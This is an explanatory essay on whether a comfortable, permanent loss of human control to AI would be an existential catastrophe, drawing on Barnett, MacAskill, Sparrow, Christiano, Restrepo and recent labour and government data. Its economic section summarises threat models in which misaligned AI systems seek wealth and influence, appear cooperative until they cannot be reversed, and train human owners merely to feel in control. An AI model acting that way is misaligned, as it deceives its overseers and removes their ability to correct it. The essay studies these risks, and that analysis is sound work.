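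The premise covers only "unintentional" disempowerment. Carlsmith does not think humans have a deep right to power over the AI systems they build. Sharing power with them may eventually be the right path, especially if the systems are conscious and cooperative, but he wants people to choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. He fears that humans will lose control before they are mature enough to make that choice.

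Because of the word "unintentional", the premise does not apply to a handover that people have thought through. The lack of intent also gives some reason for pessimism, because an AI that escaped control would have goals that nobody had picked for being good. But a handover can turn out well or badly whether or not people chose it, so the lack of a choice is weaker evidence about what the future would be worth than knowledge of the AI's goals would be.

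Gradual disempowerment is an awkward case for this premise because people might agree to every step, to save money or keep up with a competitor, without ever choosing the result. Carlsmith is writing about systems that seek power, but his standard of full knowledge suggests that a gradual handover is intentional in his sense only if people understand where the steps are leading.

### AI successors could be worth as much as we are

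In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett asks how bad misaligned AI would be according to several moral views. One is total utilitarianism, which says that the best future has the most well-being, summed over every being capable of it, human or not. Barnett concludes that, on this view, work on aligning AI with human preferences is plausibly about neutral in value.

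Barnett doubts the common picture of a misaligned AI as a machine that feels nothing and fills the universe with paperclips. Developers train AI systems largely on human data, so the systems will probably acquire human concepts of what is valuable, even if their preferences don't match ours exactly. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people believe that both octopuses and humans are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it may arise in sophisticated AI too. Achieving a goal can also be satisfying even if the goal is arbitrary, and Barnett sees no great moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch and a conscious AI's desire for a paperclip.

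He also compares AI rule with what humans would actually do, and they would not maximise well-being. Most people spend their money on themselves and their families, and would rather preserve wild habitats than convert them into something that supports more happy beings. AI systems with less attachment to nature might do better by utilitarian standards.

In a later post, *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett contrasts an AI takeover with an asteroid that destroys all complex life. The asteroid would leave nobody to build a civilisation, but after a takeover the AI systems could build one across the galaxy. He compares AI succession to each human generation dying and leaving the world to a new one. He thinks people who consider AI succession a catastrophe in itself are usually favouring their own species. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would be happy to give misaligned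 AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share his exact values.

The objection is stronger when most people survive. Barnett thinks human extinction would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, which non-lethal disempowerment would not do.

A commenter on the later post replied that an AI civilisation as valuable as a human one is a very strong claim, for which Barnett gave no evidence. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation might be much better or much worse than ours. But uncertainty in both directions doesn't make the two equally valuable on average. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI rule would be worthless, because the AI systems feel nothing and create nobody who does. For AI rule to match human control, the other outcomes would have to be worth, on average, twice as much as a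 human future. Barnett can reply that worthless outcomes are less likely than that, but this reply depends on his claims about consciousness and AI preferences being true. He accepts that someone could make a utilitarian case against AI rule by showing that AI systems would lack consciousness, cause immense suffering or care less about well-being than humans do.

The comparison with human generations is also weaker than it looks. Children inherit their parents' biology and grow up among people who teach them what to care about. Their values drift from their parents' values, but a misaligned AI's goals might start out much further from human values.

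Another reply, from a reader of the 2024 post, is that even a total utilitarian should want AI to be aligned, because people could still decide later to let AI successors spread through the universe if that turned out to be good. Barnett answered that this arbitrarily favours human values, and that waiting is not neutral, because the people now alive will die of old age in the meantime. His point about waiting matters for whether to delay AI, but a risk budget compares a world in which humans keep control with one in which they have lost it. Humanity can still create worthy successors if it keeps control, but can't replace unworthy ones once it has permanently lost it. Another commenter noted that the option is valuable only if humanity would use it reasonably, and there are reasons to doubt that it would.

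### Human control might have wasted the future anyway

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) expects people to fall far short of what they could achieve, even if they avoid every catastrophe. He separates "surviving" from "flourishing". Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. He defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

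MacAskill's own views are close to a Surviving figure above 80 per cent and a Flourishing figure below 10 per cent. At exactly 80 and 10, removing all risk to survival would add a 20 per cent chance of a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, a gain of 2 per cent of the best feasible future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add the missing 90 per cent of value in the 80 per cent of cases where we survive, a gain of 72 per cent, or 36 times as much.

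He has several reasons for his low estimate of Flourishing. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the same series, he and Fin Moorhouse suggest that most people with power might neither understand what makes a future good nor be motivated to pursue it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists further obstacles, such as false ideas that spread easily and early decisions that restrict later generations. Trade between groups with different values could still produce a good future if some of them cared enough about achieving one.

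If MacAskill is right, humanity has less to lose from disempowerment. The examples below give the best feasible future a value of 100 and extinction a value of 0. The values are illustrative, although a value of 10 for a future under human control is close to MacAskill's view.

| Expected value if humans keep control | Value under AI rule | Points lost | Share of expected value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
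| 80 | 5 | 75 | 94% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% |

Low expectations of humanity are not enough to take disempowerment off the list of existential catastrophes. If AI rule is worth nothing, disempowerment destroys all the expected value, however little there was. Extinction through nuclear war or a pandemic would also destroy only a future worth 10, so the objection lowers those losses too, and their sizes relative to disempowerment stay the same. The objection mainly affects whether people should work on preventing catastrophes or on improving the futures in which humanity survives.

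But these low expectations for the human future make the value of AI rule matter much more. If an AI future is worth 5, getting it instead of a human future worth 80 loses nearly all the value, while getting it instead of one worth 10 loses only half. Someone who accepts both Barnett's hopes for AI and MacAskill's doubts about humans might think the two futures were about equally good, and so would not consider disempowerment an existential catastrophe.

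MacAskill treats misaligned takeover as leading to a future of roughly zero value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a non-lethal version, in which a misaligned superintelligence creates a future of near zero value but conserves humans, as humans have conserved giant pandas. The example assumes that the future is nearly worthless, so it isn't evidence that a future under AI rule would be. *Better Futures* allows in a footnote that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if they converged on the right moral view and acted on it.

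A figure of zero also conflicts somewhat with the main argument of *Beyond Existential Risk*, which rejects the idea that nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless. A permanent human dictator, for instance, could produce anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. The same is presumably true of an AI ruler, so an assessor should give AI rule a range of values and say how likely each part of the range is.

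### People could live well and still be unfree

Comfort under AI rule might also make up for much of the loss. People could have money, safety, good health care and their choice of friends and hobbies. Few people today noticeably influence the direction of civilisation, so a nurse or a farmer might see little change in daily life. Their loss would depend partly on who had been in charge before. Bales points out that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a loss of democratic control.

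*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people who are free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Many people would intuitively say that such a world has a large share of the value a future could have. If there is an upper limit on how good a future can be, and this world comes close to it, AI systems could take the rest of the galaxy without destroying much value. But the people in this utopia are free, and it is debatable whether people living under an AI they could not remove would be free.

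The republican tradition in political philosophy implies that they would not. Philip Pettit, its best-known contemporary defender, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it without having to consider the interests or opinions of those it affects. On the rival view, negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. An enslaved person with a kind and permissive owner would count as largely free on the negative view, but is unfree on Pettit's because the owner could interfere at any time.

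In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023) applies this idea to superintelligence. He starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". The owner may let a dog roam freely around the house, but can withdraw that permission at will.

Sparrow says that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. This counts against the view that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary because it would interfere only for people's benefit. For Pettit, power is compatible with freedom only if people can effectively contest how it is used. Citizens can question a government and, in the end, overthrow it. Neither would have much effect against an AI that could defeat every attempt to limit its power.

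A harder case is an AI that would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow concedes that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks people would still be unfree because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be safe from domination only if it *could not* act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People under a superintelligence would have good reason to flatter it and worry about how it would respond to their plans, and they might do so even if it had always treated them well.

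Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, disagrees with Sparrow. In *Super-AI*, Luck says that if rule by a superintelligent AI were bad, this would not be because people had less freedom, provided the right kind of agent had reduced it. Such an agent would try to give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for good reasons. This is a plausible challenge to Sparrow's claim about friendly AI, but it offers little reassurance about misaligned AI, which has no particular reason to want people to be free. Bales suggests another exception, in which AI systems that care about human flourishing set up institutions to restrain those that don't. People would then be more secure, though on Sparrow's view they would still need some way to hold the institutions to account.

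According to the republican argument, disempowerment would wrong the people now alive, who would lose their standing as members of self-governing societies, and each later generation born into the same position. This would be true even if the AI systems had excellent lives of their own, and even if humans would have wasted the galaxy. The argument does not depend on the distant future, so it gives a reason to care about disempowerment even to people who doubt all estimates of what civilisation might be worth in a million years.

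It is harder to show that the wrong is as bad as extinction. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already threaten republican liberty, because they influence people who have little power over them. Many people also live under employers or governments they can't effectively challenge, and their lives are still worth living. AI rule would be worse because it would cover everyone and never end, but domination is a matter of degree. Sparrow does not rule out circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed".

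### The premises about value

A reader can get from comfortable disempowerment to existential catastrophe by two routes, which need different premises.

The more common argument that the loss is bad enough rests on the value of the long-term future. It assumes that most of this value lies in what civilisation could become rather than in the comfort of the humans living in it, that the value depends heavily on the aims of whoever is in charge, and that misaligned AI would produce far less of it, on average, than people would. Barnett disputes the third assumption, and the first may fail if value has an upper limit.

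The other route treats self-government as a large part of what makes a human future good. On this view, disempowerment can be existential even if the AI is kind and everyone is rich, but only if freedom is given a great deal of weight. If living under an unaccountable AI made every life a fifth less good and changed nothing else, the future would lose a fifth of its value, which is enormous over all of history but well short of half.

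| What the reader values | Verdict on permanent AI rule over prosperous people |
|---|---|
| Total well-being, whoever has it | Existential only if AI rule would produce much less of it |
| A good life for a large human population, with little value beyond that | A lesser harm |
| The survival of the human species | A lesser harm, as long as the species remains safe |
| The welfare of people alive now | A lesser harm, and possibly a gain |
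| Self-government, as most of what makes a human future good | Existential, even if the AI is kind |

Barnett calls the third view in the table "human species preservationism", and it is the one he thinks rests on favouritism towards humans. It gives stronger grounds for opposing extinction than any other view he discusses, but little reason to oppose a future in which AI systems keep humanity safe and ignore its wishes. Opposing that future requires caring about what humans decide as well as whether they exist.

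People who care mainly about the present generation might even accept AI rule in exchange for what AI could give them. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which, on one common assumption about how people value extra consumption, the gains from AI could justify a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that assumption implies as people get richer, the acceptable risk is much smaller, unless AI also lengthens lives. Someone willing to take such a risk of death would presumably give up their vote for smaller gains. But the model weighs consumption and years of life, and has no term for freedom. A reader who accepts Sparrow's argument would have to add one, and might then reject a trade that is worthwhile in the original model.

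## Trace the economic route: income, ownership and control of production

People influence an economy by working in it, owning its land and companies, and spending money that firms compete to earn. For AI to take control of production peacefully, each of these would have to give people much less influence than it does now. People could still work, own shares and buy things, but have little effect on what the economy makes or whom it serves.

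### Two versions of the route

In the first version, misaligned AI systems seek wealth because it helps them pursue their own goals. They earn it by selling useful services and spend it on computing power and human helpers. They grow until firms and governments can't manage without them, and after that nobody can control them.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained how such systems could arise by accident. Training tries out a huge number of possible systems and keeps those that score well. He argued that a system that sought influence for its own sake would score well too, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence. If the trainers then favoured systems that seemed nice, they would be rewarding the ability to seem nice. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. He found some reassurance in the fact that training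 changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they were clever enough to gain from seeking influence.

In Christiano's story, these systems spend their early years making money for themselves and their owners and giving sensible advice. They stop cooperating once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. He expected this to cause a lot of obvious destruction. He added that "bloodless revolutions" were possible if the systems worked legally or by deception, but he gave no reason to think them more likely than violent ones.

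The second version is the economic side of gradual disempowerment. It rests on Kulveit and colleagues' point that societies have served people partly because they needed them. An employer who needs staff has to pay them, train them and keep them reasonably content. An employer who can run the business on AI saves money by doing none of this. Their economic argument has roughly five steps:

1. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and firms that refuse lose customers to firms that don't.
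2. They replace managers for the same reason, since a person who has to approve each decision slows the company down.
3. Wages become a smaller part of total income, and the owners of the machines receive more of it.
4. Firms produce for whoever has money to spend, so ordinary people's wishes have less effect on production.
5. The remaining human owners can't follow what their companies are doing, and approve whatever the AI recommends.

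Kulveit and colleagues also think losses in one part of society make it harder to resist losses in another. People with a smaller share of income have less to spend on political campaigns, governments that don't need workers have less reason to protect them, and a culture shaped by AI may produce fewer people who object.

Removing every power-seeking AI system would prevent the first version but not the second. In an interview with Wiblin, Kulveit's co-author Duvenaud described an economic decline that begins with unemployment and ends with people competing against machines for resources.

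### Companies that pursue what they can measure

Christiano's essay also tells a story between the two versions. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach goals that can be measured quickly. If a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice, it can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Bob can't use the same method to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants. Machine learning makes tasks like the campaign's much easier, and Christiano expects the gap between the two kinds of task to widen.

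He gives several examples of how a measure could improve without the goal behind it improving. A police force can reduce reported crimes without preventing crime, and a service can raise people's reported satisfaction without improving their lives. The most relevant example here is that "wealth on paper" could grow without effective control over resources. Christiano thinks a company that uses AI to maximise profit will at first do so mostly by making things people want, but will eventually do better by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Its investors will still own their shares, and some will try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers will have learned to make them *feel* they have had an effect.

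People would notice some of these failures and correct them, perhaps by choosing a better measure of success or banning a particular form of manipulation. Christiano worries that the corrections would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would hand them to AI as well, which would also pursue something easy to measure. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer, and well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano has since accepted that this stage might look brief to an onlooker, because advancing AI could quickly make matters worse.

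*Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* took the argument to be mainly about competition in business and politics. Christiano replied that organisations pursuing measurable goals tend to beat those that don't, because such goals are easier to pursue, and that he was not predicting fiercer competition. He was agnostic about whether AI systems would pursue the measures used in training or unrelated goals of their own, and thought the difference did not matter much. It matters to an assessor, though, because evidence about power-seeking bears on the second possibility and very little on the first.

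The weak point in Christiano's argument is the claim that corrections will fall behind, which requires AI to improve manipulation faster than it improves checking. He gives reasons to fear this but doesn't show that it will happen. Auditors, courts and consumer groups already exist because profit is an imperfect measure of value, and AI could make them better at their jobs.

### A model in which labour's share falls to zero

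Economists can study Kulveit's third step without deciding what goals AI systems have. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude.

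The model begins with a list of all the kinds of work an economy needs. For each kind of work ω, the amount done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to that work, and α is how much computing power it takes to do what one person does. If α is infinite, computers can't do the work at all. Total output depends on the amounts of all the different kinds of work, and doubling every amount doubles output.

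Restrepo assumes that every α eventually becomes finite and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit. He includes physical work by assuming that computers can control machines and, where necessary, treating Q as a bundle of energy and computing power. He gives a very high α to work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy. A tireless AI therapist that knew its patient perfectly might make up for not being human, but it would need a great deal of computing power.

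He then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, and he suggests it may include growing food, producing energy, policing and making decisions. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, and might include crafts, hospitality and judging court cases. He proves that AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If his examples are right, people could keep running restaurants and hearing court cases in an economy where AI made most of the important decisions.

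This result appears to conflict with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Having people specialise in an essential task and leave the rest to AI, as the principle might suggest, would not work for long, because the supply of human work is fixed while computing power keeps growing. If only people did the essential task, it would hold back the whole economy, and it would soon be worth using computers for it too.

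Once AI does some of every kind of work, a person who does a task frees the computing power it would otherwise have used. Labour can therefore be expressed in units of computing power. Restrepo writes CEU, for compute-equivalent units, for the computing power needed to replace a person at the most computationally demanding task their skills allow. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is

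Y = A × (Q + total CEU of all workers)

where A is the output that one extra unit of computing power produces. Since a competitive market pays people what they add to output, each person earns A × CEU. Wages as a share of total income are then

labour's share = total CEU of all workers / (Q + total CEU of all workers)

The numerator stays fixed while Q grows, so the share falls towards zero. Individual wages don't fall with it, because computing power is still scarce and people who save some of it are worth paying. People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than A × CEU, because at a higher wage it would be profitable to automate their work.

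Wages could even keep rising in a second version of the model, where AI also does scientific research and better technology makes both computers and people more productive. Restrepo's equations imply that wages would then grow as fast as technology, and that output would grow faster because computing power is growing too. For instance, if computing power grew by 10 per cent a year and β, his measure of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, were 2, wages would grow by about 5 per cent a year and output by 15 per cent.

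Restrepo's figures for computing power suggest how far away this is. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10²¹ operations a second, and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and their capacity would have to become 80,000 to 8 million times larger to match 8 billion people. But he also cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, at which point human labour would be worth less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. Brain estimates are a rough guide to the model's CEU, since software might do a job with much less computation than a brain uses.

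How people experience the change depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but software is the obstacle, each breakthrough automates a task at once, and the people who did it may suddenly lose income. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), commenting on the paper in *Discussion*, praised its economic definition of AGI and called the future it describes possible and radical.

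### A worked example

In this invented example, an economy has 100 workers, no computers, and an output of 1 unit per worker. AI then becomes able to do all work. Replacing one worker takes 2 units of computing power, each of which produces 1 unit of output, so the wage is 2 units of output.

| Stage | Computing power | Total output | Wage per worker | Wages as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
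| Before AI | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| AI can do all work | 200 | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| Later | 1,800 | 2,000 | 2 | 10% |
| Much later | 19,800 | 20,000 | 2 | 1% |

Every worker is twice as rich as before, but workers' combined wages now buy only 1 per cent of the economy's output. If they all stopped work, output would fall by 1 per cent, whereas a strike in the first economy would have stopped all production.

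Whether the workers have lost control of production depends on who owns the computers. If the workers own all of them, they receive the entire output and each has an income of 200. If they own a tenth, each has an income of 21.8, and together they receive about 11 per cent of output. An assessor can use labour's share to judge how much bargaining power people have lost as workers, but not what they have kept as owners.

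### What the job figures show so far

American data show some signs of the early steps. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The study compared white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. It found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

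Most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, that share hardly changed. The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the gap.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the method. An earlier estimate by Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, in *Three Million Missing Jobs* was twice as large. He extended the 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9 per cent a year and found employment about 8 per cent below that trend. This implies a trend level of about 37.5 million jobs, so he was probably counting a wider group of industries as well as using a different period.

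The figures on output are more directly relevant to disempowerment. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) cites Levanon's finding that the core white-collar industries had continued to grow while their employment fell by 1.9 per cent from its November 2022 peak. These industries produce more than 40 per cent of US GDP with 20 per cent of the country's workers. The third step would begin with this kind of growth alongside falling employment, but ordinary productivity growth can look the same.

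The change seems to have affected new graduates most. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13 per cent, among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries.

Edlich and Slok (2026), two researchers at the asset manager Apollo, report different results in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used records of Claude use to compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. In occupations with high AI use, real wage growth dropped by 6.7 per cent after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. The drop was largest among the lowest-paid, and top earners showed no significant change. They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

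These studies disagree about whether AI has reduced hiring or pay, perhaps because one compares industries and another compares occupations. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that would be about 1 per cent of American employment. The studies also cover only work, and the income that workers lose still goes to companies with human shareholders. The studies therefore offer weak evidence that AI has begun to replace people, but none that people have begun to lose control of production.

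AI agents that spend their users' money bear more closely on control. A person who asks an assistant to do the weekly shop still owns the money, and can set a budget or stop using the assistant. But shops now have to get the assistant to choose them, and the person's tastes affect production only as far as the assistant follows them. The person gains influence if the assistant buys what they would have chosen with more time, and loses some if it favours sellers who pay its maker. To tell which is happening, one would need to know how many purchases nobody reviews and how often people overrule the assistant or switch to another, neither of which can be learned from the number of people using such agents.

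### The argument that people cannot end up poorer

Restrepo's paper contains the strongest economic argument against the darker versions of this story, though he did not write it as a reply to Kulveit. He proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things exactly as people do today, they would earn at least today's wages. If they would earn more there than in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges its workers to produce as much as possible, so wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as in the zone.

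The proof assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. If farms in the AI-free zone have to outbid data centres for land and energy, the people there may be unable to live as they do today. Restrepo acknowledges this, but answers that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he says, total income from wages and land would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

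Everyone owns their own labour, but tenants own no land, so rising land prices would make them poorer and landowners richer. People as a group could gain while many of them struggled to pay for housing and food. The result also depends on the AI economy respecting property and leaving people free to withdraw. That is a reasonable starting assumption for a country with working courts, but someone worried about permanent disempowerment is asking whether it would remain true.

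Restrepo's argument shows that, under its assumptions, competition from AI need not make humanity poorer. It gives less reason to expect that people would keep their influence. Restrepo ends by observing that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Kulveit and colleagues fear this loss of leverage, and they can accept Restrepo's whole model without giving up their main claim.

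### Owning the capital

If wages shrink to almost nothing as a share of income, people's economic influence depends on what they own. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) finds Kulveit's economic argument unconvincing because, even if human labour lost its value, some people would still receive a large income from capital they own, and superhuman AI could invest that income for them. If AI systems invest well, their clients have no obvious reason to fall behind.

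Davidson specifies that only "a small fraction" of humans would own this capital. If a few thousand shareholders controlled the economy, that would be rule by a few humans, which belongs in a separate entry.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2025) accepts that humanity might live comfortably on its investments, and calls this perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a human point of view. But he doubts it would last, and compares human owners to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats could keep their land and still lose their position, because the new wealth came from factories and railways and land became a smaller part of the economy.

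Owners can also fall behind because they have to live on some of their returns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people own 90 per cent of all capital and automated organisations that answer to no human owner hold the other 10 per cent. Both earn a 10 per cent return each year. People spend half of their returns and reinvest the rest, so their capital grows by 5 per cent a year, while the automated organisations reinvest everything.

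| Years | Capital owned by people | Total capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| 25 | 305 | 413 | 74% |
| 50 | 1,032 | 2,206 | 47% |
| 100 | 11,835 | 149,641 | 8% |

After a century, people are more than 130 times as rich but own a twelfth of the economy, even though nobody has stolen from them. This result depends on how much they spend. People that rich could live very well on a tiny part of their returns, and if they reinvested nearly all the rest, their share would hardly fall. They might also hold funds that invest in the entire economy, but a fund can buy only companies that sell shares, and these organisations might never sell any.

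The example also depends on capital that no human owns. Millidge's comparison has the same problem, since the industrialists who overtook the aristocracy could legally own factories, while an AI system today can't legally own anything. As long as people own every machine, competition among machines can move wealth from one person to another but not away from people altogether.

### Whether an owner who delegates everything is still in control

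Shareholders can lose control of a company without selling any shares. In 1967 the economist Harold Demsetz described shareholders as essentially lenders of equity capital, who own their shares rather than the corporation. They take part in infrequent decisions such as mergers and leave the rest to managers. This arrangement works tolerably well today because some people understand the business and shareholders can replace managers who serve them badly.

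AI managers might weaken both safeguards. Shareholders who wanted to dismiss an AI manager would have to judge its performance from reports prepared by AI, and its replacement would probably be another AI. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, people would have no alternative workforce, and the system would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the change. If AI systems are counted, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing it.

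This objection is much weaker if the AI managers are trustworthy. Davidson points out that humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that handing decisions to aligned AI might increase people's effective control over what happens. A patient who follows a good surgeon's advice gets more of what they want than one who insists on directing the operation. On this view, owners can delegate every decision and still be in control if the AI systems pursue what the owners would want on reflection and would step aside if asked.

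The two versions of the economic route therefore depend on different failures. In a bid for wealth, AI managers pursue their own goals while the owners still believe themselves in charge, so the risk depends on how likely misalignment is and how well people can detect it. Competition among loyal AI systems leaves the owners in control unless they have to give up that control to keep up with rivals. An owner who insists on understanding each decision might go out of business, but one who only keeps the right to dismiss the AI loses very little speed. Of the five steps in Kulveit's argument, the last is the hardest to reach without some misalignment, even if it is only the kind Christiano describes, in which advisers learn to please their clients.

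### Barring AI from owning property

A government could try to keep the economy under human control by banning AI systems from owning anything. People would then keep the legal title to factories and data centres. The ban would also make the first version harder, because an AI could acquire wealth only through human front men or a company whose directors followed its advice. Ord's illustration includes such helpers, so a ban might not prevent it. Nor would a ban stop a human owner from approving everything an AI recommends.

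The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, the "A-corp", partly to settle who is liable when an agent causes harm. It considers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment and might lead to AI systems controlling much of the economy. It replies that AI will become an increasingly important part of the economy in any case, and that governments could redistribute income to people who lose their jobs.

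The compound-growth example needed capital that no human owns, and A-corps could supply it. Whether they would depends on the law, which could require each one to have human shareholders, limit how much it may keep, or tax its profits and pay everyone a share. Restrepo similarly suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Such measures would let people keep a large claim on output even after their work had become almost worthless.

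All of them rely on a government that remains able and willing to tax and regulate AI companies. For forms of disempowerment that redistribution can't fix, *How to Count AIs* suggests political remedies, on the grounds that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that those powers would remain effective once the state no longer depended on its citizens' work.

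## Trace the political route: governments that no longer need their citizens

The taxes and rules that could protect people in an automated economy might fail even if ministers, parliaments and voters kept all their legal powers. A minister has formal authority over a decision when the law gives them the final say. They have effective control only if they also understand the choice, have a real alternative, and have staff or systems that will carry out their decision.

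### How control could move without any change in the law

Officials might first delegate analysis to AI. American agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes agencies developing AI tools to sort those comments. An official who reads only the sorted version depends on the tool to flag an unusual objection. Human assistants have long filtered information for officials, so this step alone takes away little human control.

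Drafting gives more influence, because whoever writes a draft settles most of the details before anyone debates them. In December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff of the US Department of Transportation that Google's AI model Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations, ProPublica reported. The department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, according to Ascher (2026). Writing and revising a complex rule can otherwise take months or years. Undark (2026) quoted the department's standard: "We want good enough."

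Once drafts arrive in minutes, the people who check them become the slowest part of the process. Justin Ubert, a division chief at the Federal Transit Administration, noted that many people already see humans as a "choke point" and predicted that people would eventually only oversee "AI-to-AI interactions", ProPublica reported. An agency in a hurry might let AI make routine decisions and refer only unusual cases to a person, but then the AI would also decide which cases were unusual.

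Governments next lose the staff who could do the work themselves. Suppose an agency has 100 rule-writers who complete 50 rules a year. AI takes over 85 per cent of the work, and the agency keeps 15 people and still produces 50 rules. A new minister then distrusts the AI's drafts and orders staff to write every rule by hand. At the old rate, 15 people can complete only seven or eight rules a year. The minister can hire more, but the former staff have found other jobs and the recruits have few people to learn from. The minister still has the legal right to reject the AI's work, but doing so would cut the agency's output by about 85 per cent.

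Elections could continue. Voters could replace the minister, but the next one would inherit the same 15 people and the same AI. Parties might campaign on very different programmes and then choose among options the same AI had prepared, using its forecasts of what each would cost.

Delegating government work to AI could make elections matter more. Civil servants can delay or dilute a policy they dislike, whereas an obedient AI could let a new government carry out its promises quickly. Voters, like company owners who delegate to AI, lose control only if the systems are misaligned or competition makes checking them impractical.

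### What governments have handed over so far

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish delegation from disempowerment, which gives a useful test for real cases. The test is whether people still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

The most detailed case comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), an investigation by Steven Hsieh, used the ChatGPT history of Lee Spell, the city manager since 2014, which covered 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026. According to AI Governance Institute's summary of the investigation, *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), Spell had ChatGPT write whole ordinances and policies from single prompts. One prompt produced an anti-discrimination policy that passed four days later with only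 the contact details changed. Before the council voted, nobody told it that AI had written the texts.

In December 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT to rewrite data centre rules proposed in another Georgia county for use in Kingsland. The council passed the result unanimously, and one member praised whoever had put it together (Wilkins, 2026, *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*). A landowner then applied to rezone about 700 acres of forest for a technology park, and residents objected fiercely. It emerged that the city had not held the public hearing that state law required.

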